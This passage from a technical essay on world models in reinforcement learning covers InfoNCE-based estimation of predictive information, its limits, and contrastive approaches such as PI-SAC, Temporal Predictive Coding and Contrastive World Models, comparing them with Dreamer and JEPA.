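Each was evaluated only three times, and some results varied by about 10 percentage points, so the size of each gain is uncertain. But predictive training improved results in all three comparisons, and in the simulations too. For a network trained on all three skills together, the relative improvement in success rate over the same method without predictive training was a quarter on familiar tasks and 28% on tasks it had not practised.

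This is good evidence that learning to predict the results of actions can help a robot earn task reward. It doesn't show what the robot would do if it chose its actions to maximise predictive information. The underlying learning method also mattered, since the arm almost never succeeded when Lee and colleagues added predictive training to another common method.

The researchers also compared the estimated predictive information in successful and failed attempts. It was generally higher in the successful ones. It was much lower in attempts where the network's prediction of its future reward was far off, and all of those attempts failed. However, better prediction may not have caused the success. An arm that has knocked its target out of reach may be in a situation that was rare in training, where the network is poor at both predicting and acting.

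## World models trained to maximise the objective

Predictive information can't be calculated directly from camera images, so the kitchen arm's network learned by picking out what happened next from among alternatives. The robots of Zahedi and colleagues could count how often one wheel speed followed another because they distinguished only four speeds. But even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and a moving camera almost never records the same image twice.

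### Why counting fails

As in Still and Bialek's calculation for clusters, counting exaggerates information when data are scarce. If m combinations of state and action have no connection with n possible observations, counts from N steps still give an average score of about

(m − 1)(n − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With ten combinations and ten observations, the error is 0.58 bits after 100 steps and 0.006 bits after 10,000.

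More data does not improve the estimate when the observations are images. If every image in a record of N steps is different, each one appears to determine what follows, so the estimate of the remaining uncertainty is zero and the estimate of H(O) is log₂ N. The estimated predictive information is therefore 9.97 bits for a record of 1,000 steps and 19.93 bits for a record of a million, whether the camera filmed a working clock or television static.

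A trained model's log-loss on fresh data avoids this error. But turning the loss into a score requires knowing H(O), and the model has to assign a probability to every possible image. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods in which H(O) cancels out.

### Picking out the true future

The most common of these methods is InfoNCE, which Aäron van den Oord and co-workers introduced in 2018. It turns prediction into a multiple-choice test:

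1. Take K moments from the agent's record. Each consists of a state, an action and the observation that followed.
2. Give a neural network the state and action from one moment, together with all K observations. One of them is the true future and the others are decoys.
3. The network scores each observation, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.
4. The loss is −log₂ of the true future's probability.

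The estimate of the mutual information is then

log₂ K − average loss.

A network that cannot distinguish between four candidates gives each one a probability of 1/4. Its loss is 2 bits, so the estimate is zero. A network that gives the true future a probability of 0.9 each time has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the estimate is 1.85 bits.

Poole and colleagues were the first to prove that, on average, the estimate never exceeds the true mutual information. The reason is that before the network receives the state and action, all K candidates are equally likely to be the true future, so the uncertainty is log₂ K bits. The state and action can reduce this uncertainty by at most the number of bits they share with the true future, because they are unrelated to the decoys. The network's average loss is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains.

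The loss also can't fall below zero, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. With 256 candidates the limit is 8 bits, and each additional bit requires twice as many candidates. This limit isn't a problem in *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), which applies InfoNCE to physical systems with at most a few bits to measure, but successive camera images may share far more information.

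The estimate is too low even when the true value is below the ceiling, because some decoys fit the state and action as well as the true future does. The table shows the best possible average estimate, in bits, for a world where all observations are equally common and the state and action determine the next one exactly.

| True value | Estimate with 4 candidates | With 64 | With 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
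| 2 | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 5.77 | 7.17 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 |

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, also conclude that InfoNCE never reaches the true mutual information with a finite number of candidates. But their formula for its largest possible value can't be right in general. When the true value is 2 bits, the formula gives a maximum of 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64, and InfoNCE exceeds both in the world in the table.

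The network scores observations and never has to generate an image. The optimal scores reflect how much more probable each observation is after the given state and action than it is overall. A detail that is equally likely to appear in a decoy and in the true future doesn't help the network tell them apart, so the network can ignore it.

### What no estimator can guarantee

Other methods have no fixed ceiling, but Poole and colleagues report that their estimates vary greatly when the true value is large. The researchers propose a compromise that raises the ceiling but makes the estimates vary more.

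A more basic limit comes from the size of the sample. A thousand images without a repeat might come from a source of endless variety, or from one with only 50 million equally likely images, which would produce a repeat in only about one in a hundred samples of that size. That second source has an entropy of 25.6 bits, so nobody can safely guarantee a higher entropy from such a sample. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to it.

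McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, turned this argument into a theorem. If a method's result is a valid lower bound at least 99% of the time, whatever the source, then with N samples that result will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time (a nat is 1.44 bits). With a million samples the limit is 47 bits, and raising it to 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples.

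Estimates without a guarantee can go higher. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict observations without the clues and another to predict them with the clues, then subtracting the second model's log-loss from the first's. The result can be too high or too low, depending on which model is worse. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared three families of estimators on artificial data and real images, and found that each beat the others under some conditions.

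A poor estimate can still be a good training signal. Ryu and colleagues modified InfoNCE by sometimes giving the network a batch that contains only decoys. This made the estimates much more accurate, but the networks' internal descriptions of images were no more useful for later tasks. InfoNCE can therefore train a world model even though its value doesn't reliably measure how many bits the model has captured.

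### Half of Still's problem

Still's agent uses predictive information to choose both its summary of history and its policy. The systems in the rest of this section use it only for the summary, and choose their policies to maximise task reward.

Using the objective only to train a world model avoids some of the difficulties with the full objective. For a fixed record of experience, the entropy of the observations, H(O), does not change, so the score can rise only if the summary becomes more informative. But these systems can't show whether the objective leads to good exploration, because an agent of this kind has no reason to play with a lamp that earns no reward.

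For the summary alone, the action's own contribution doesn't matter either. By the chain rule,

I(S,A;O) = I(A;O) + I(S;O|A),

and the first term is the same for every summary. What training improves is how much the state tells about the future once the action is known.

Many of these systems predict several steps ahead from the present state and the sequence of actions in between. If the agent reacts to what it sees along the way, its later actions carry information about the observations that prompted them. The score then includes the influence of observations on actions as well as the influence of actions on observations, as it did for the agent that pressed its button whenever the flickering lamp was on.

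### What the summary has to contain

If a summary merges two states, the agent has to treat them alike. A bad merger can therefore prevent the agent from learning the best policy, however long it trains. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) analysed three objectives for learning a summary. They call an objective sufficient if the summaries that maximise it merge two states only when each action has the same value in both. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. Z is the summary of the present state and Z' is that of the next state.

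| Objective | Formula | Sufficient for every task? | What the summary may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward information | I(Z,A;Z') | Yes | Only what has no bearing on future states |
| State-only information | I(Z;Z') | No | Things that the agent's own actions decide |
| Inverse information | I(A;Z'\|Z) | No | Things that the agent can't influence |

Forward information is Still's score applied to summaries. State-only information is the measure used for most of the robots, and inverse information is the part of the score that comes from the action.

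The proof for forward information has four steps:

1. No summary can have more forward information than the full state.
2. If a summary has just as much, the rest of the state gives no further information about the next state once the summary and action are known.
3. Future rewards depend on the states that the agent reaches, so the rest of the state gives no further information about them either.
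4. Two states with the same summary therefore promise the same reward for every action.

The theorem assumes that the training data cover every action in every state and that learning finds the exact maximum. It also assumes that reward depends only on the state. Suppose instead that a signal turns red or green at random at each step, and the agent earns a reward for pressing a button on green. Because the signal is random and doesn't affect later states, the summary can leave it out, and then the agent can't tell when to press.

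The push-button lamp shows why state-only information can fail. If the agent presses at random, the lamp's present state doesn't help predict its next one, so a summary that omits the lamp loses no state-only information. But an agent whose goal is to keep the lamp on needs its present state to decide whether to press. Rakelly and colleagues give an example with four states, two of which require opposite actions to reach a reward. Merging these two keeps state-only information at its maximum but cuts the reward the agent can earn from 1.0 to 0.5.

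Inverse information fails in another four-state example, where the agent again gets half the reward. The agent can merge two states that require different actions to reach the reward and still work out from each transition which action it took. Requiring the summary to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help if that reward is the same in both states. Similarly, a self-driving car might not represent the colour of a traffic light, because it can't influence the colour.

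To test the theory, Rakelly and colleagues used a video game in which a paddle has to catch falling fruit. They trained each summary on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent on top of it to earn reward. With inverse information, the summary recorded the fruit's position poorly, and the agent learned more slowly and caught less. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open. With state-only information, the summary predicted the gripper's state no better than chance, so the best the agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. Forward information did at least as well as learning from reward alone in both games.

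The differences grew when the researchers covered the background with coloured circles that changed at every step. Forward information also worked in the first game when the circles bounced predictably. But Rakelly and colleagues warn that it might fail with a more complicated background, because a network of limited size could use its capacity to predict the background instead of the fruit.

### Predictive summaries in 2020 and 2021

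In *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (2020), Lee, Fischer and colleagues added predictive training to an existing reinforcement learning method and called the result PI-SAC. The network forms a description Z from recent images and the next few actions, and InfoNCE rewards it for identifying the images and rewards that followed. A penalty discourages details of the past that have no counterpart in the future. The network maximises

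I(Z; future) − β I(Z; past | future),

where "past" includes the planned actions and β sets the strength of the penalty. As in the kitchen arm, predictive training affects the policy only through shared network layers.

They tested PI-SAC on simulated control tasks with camera images. CURL matches two crops of the present image, DrQ relies on randomly shifted images, and SLAC learns a model of how the hidden state changes. These are the average scores after 100,000 steps, out of a possible 1,000:

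| Task | PI-SAC | CURL | DrQ | SLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 933 | 769 | 913 | 756 |
| Swinging up a pole | 816 | 582 | 759 | 305 |
| Running (cheetah) | 460 | 299 | 344 | 344 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 957 | 767 | 901 | 859 |
| Reaching for a target | 758 | 538 | 601 | 305 |
| Walking | 514 | 403 | 612 | 541 |

PI-SAC led on five of the six tasks. On the walking task, it trailed DrQ and SLAC at first but led slightly by 500,000 steps. The systems differ in many ways, so two narrower comparisons give better evidence that prediction helps. Adding predictive training to the same underlying method improved learning on all three tasks tested with shifted images. Predicting the future also worked better than matching a shifted copy of the present, whatever the value of β.

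Some compression also helped. On the running task, the description retained about 1,370 bits about the past that were irrelevant to the future when there was no penalty, and about 9 with the best value of β. Too strong a penalty made the agent perform worse.

The reaching task revealed a serious weakness of contrastive training. The target stays in one place during an episode but moves between episodes, and the decoys came from other episodes. The network could therefore identify the true future from the target alone, without learning anything about the arm, and its description left the arm out completely. When the images were shifted at random by up to four pixels, the description included both target and arm.

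In *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space*, Nguyen, Shu and colleagues (2021) trained a complete world model with a contrastive objective. They started from Dreamer, a system that learns a world model and then trains its policy on futures that the model predicts. Dreamer's model learns by reconstructing each image from its internal state. Temporal Predictive Coding instead trains the network to identify the encoding of the current image from earlier encodings and actions.

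On six ordinary control tasks, with three runs each, Temporal Predictive Coding kept up with Dreamer on all but one. When natural videos replaced the plain backgrounds, Dreamer failed on all six. After a million steps with the videos, Temporal Predictive Coding was clearly the best of four methods on two tasks and roughly level with another contrastive method on two more. No method had learned the remaining two by then, but both contrastive methods mastered one of them by two million steps.

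*Mutual Information Maximization for Robust Plannable Representations* (Ding, Clavera and Abbeel, 2020) had already reported similar robustness with a sphere and a cube in the background. But these objects jumped to a random place at every step, so they carried no information about the future and representing them did not increase the objective. Natural videos are a harder test because they are partly predictable.

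### Contrastive World Models

Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, applies a measure very close to Still's to the same kind of system. The model maximises a lower bound on

I([sₜ, aₜ:ₜ₊ₕ]; oₜ₊ₕ),

the information that the present internal state and a sequence of actions give about the observation h steps later. This replaces the part of Dreamer that redraws images. The full training objective adds up three terms:

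- **Contrast:** the network divides the future image into patches and has to distinguish each true patch from the corresponding patches of other images in the batch. The term is the average over all patches.
- **Transition:** a penalty applies when the state that the model predicted differs from the state it infers after seeing the next image.
- **Reward:** the internal state has to predict the task reward.

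A patch can't contain more information about the past than the whole image does, so the average over patches is still a lower bound once log K is added. Using patches may also prevent shortcuts like the one in the reaching task, since a single revealing object doesn't identify every part of the image.

Li compared this model with Dreamer and with momentum prediction, which has no decoys and predicts a learned description of the future image, produced by a slowly changing copy of the network. All three systems learned a policy from task reward in the same way. The tasks were spinning an object with a finger, running as a cheetah and walking, with three runs of a million steps for each.

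| Background | Contrastive model | Dreamer | Momentum prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | About equal to the others in the end | About equal | About equal |
| Coloured balls bouncing off the edges | Matched or beat Dreamer on two tasks | Much lower reward at running | Hardly improved on any task |
| Natural colour videos | Clearly best on all three tasks | Little progress | Stayed close to random behaviour |

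The contrastive model also took less time per training step, because it had no images to draw.

The comparison with Dreamer is good evidence that contrast can replace reconstruction in a world model and that it handles busy backgrounds better. But the evidence is limited to three runs on three tasks, and Li gives learning curves but no final scores. It's also hard to tell which change was responsible. According to Li's formulas, momentum prediction predicts the future description from the present state alone, while the contrastive model also receives the actions. The two also differ in their use of patches. The failure of momentum prediction therefore doesn't show that decoys are essential.

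### Why doesn't the model learn the background?

Li's explanation is that the internal state has to predict the future but doesn't have to redraw the background. This explains why the model can ignore static, but not why it can ignore bouncing balls, which are highly predictable. If the balls move independently of the robot, their predictive information adds to the robot's, so an internal state that tracks both should score higher on the exact objective than one that tracks only the robot.

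The ceiling of InfoNCE removes most of this advantage. Suppose the robot and the balls each provide 10 bits, and the network has to choose among 256 candidates. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier table, a summary that tracks only the robot reaches 7.76 bits, and so does one that tracks only the balls. Tracking both raises the estimate to 8.00, a gain of 0.24 bits instead of 10. The network can therefore ignore either the background or the robot with little loss, as PI-SAC did with the arm. If each episode has its own video, the background may even be the easiest clue to the correct candidate.

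Something else must therefore favour the robot, most likely the reward term. Nguyen and colleagues raised the weight on reward prediction from 1 to 100 or 1,000 when they introduced natural videos, and describe learning the reward jointly as crucial in that setting. When the backgrounds changed at random, only the robot was predictable, so the world model worked even when they trained the reward predictor separately. Li's objective also includes a reward term, but the paper doesn't give its weight.

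A stronger reward term isn't enough on its own, because Dreamer had the same increased weights in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment and still failed. Dreamer has to reconstruct every pixel of an image, and most pixels belong to the background. A contrastive model can do well while ignoring the background, so a strong reward term can make it represent the robot without much loss elsewhere.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain the results with natural videos, and they offer two possible reasons. Much of a video may be truly unpredictable, or it may be predictable in principle but too hard for a network of this size. In the second case, a larger network might learn more of the background and become worse at the task. Neither reason explains well why their method also clearly beat Dreamer when the background moved in a simple, easily predictable way.

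The experiments don't show how much each factor contributes. One could train Li's model without the reward term, vary the number of candidates, and test each time whether the positions of the balls can be recovered from the internal state. Nguyen and colleagues did part of this by training a separate network to redraw the scene from their model's internal state. With natural videos, the network reproduced the robot better than the background.

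Predictive information alone can't always determine what an agent should remember. The falling fruit in the catching game and the bouncing balls are both predictable, and the agent can't influence either. The fruit matters only because the task rewards catching it, so an agent without that reward can't tell which of the two to remember. Using the action's share of predictive information, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues did, removes irrelevant backgrounds but may also remove the fruit.

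### Reconstruction, contrast and latent prediction in 2026

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes models that predict future observations from models that learn internal representations and predict how these change. Models of the second kind can still learn from pixels, as Dreamer does by reconstructing images from its internal state. According to Li, the Dreamer and Genie series have driven much of the progress in world models, and both learn by reconstructing or predicting pixels. DreamerV3 mastered more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates interactive worlds in real time from a text description.

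An early contrastive version of Dreamer, tested in 2020, did worse than the reconstruction version on most tasks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it matched each internal state with its own image instead of a future one. It therefore rewarded the network for recording as much of the present as possible, including the background. When they removed the predictive part of their own method and kept only this kind of matching, the method failed on all three tasks they tried.

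The main alternative that doesn't predict pixels is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts a learned description of one part of an image or video from the description of another part, so it can leave out unpredictable detail. It doesn't need decoys, but it must avoid collapse, where the network gives every image the same description. Its predictions are then perfect but useless, as they are for an agent that never touches the lamp's switch. In terms of mutual information, training for accurate prediction lowers H(Z'|Z,A), and something else must keep H(Z') high. In a contrastive model, the decoys keep it high, because the model couldn't pick out the true future if all the descriptions were identical.

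| Approach | What the model has to get right | What prevents an empty description | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | Every part of the image | The image has to be redrawn from it | Irrelevant detail dominates |
| Contrast | Which future is the true one | Decoys | One easy clue is enough to pass the test |
| Prediction of descriptions without contrast | The description of the target | A slowly changing copy of the network, or a penalty on how the descriptions are distributed | Collapse |

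LeWorldModel, which Lucas Maes and co-workers introduced in 2026, is the closest rival to Li's method. It predicts the next description, and a penalty prevents collapse by keeping the distribution of descriptions close to Gaussian. According to Li, it trains stably from raw images without the special techniques that earlier versions needed, but it has only about 15 million parameters and was tested in four environments with stationary backgrounds.

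Li's experiments don't directly compare the two methods. Momentum prediction is an older type of model that doesn't use contrast, so its failure is weak evidence about LeWorldModel. JEPA models have also been trained on large video collections, whereas Li's experiments are small and use an older network design. Contrast is a promising option for cluttered scenes, but it hasn't yet been tested against the newest latent prediction methods.
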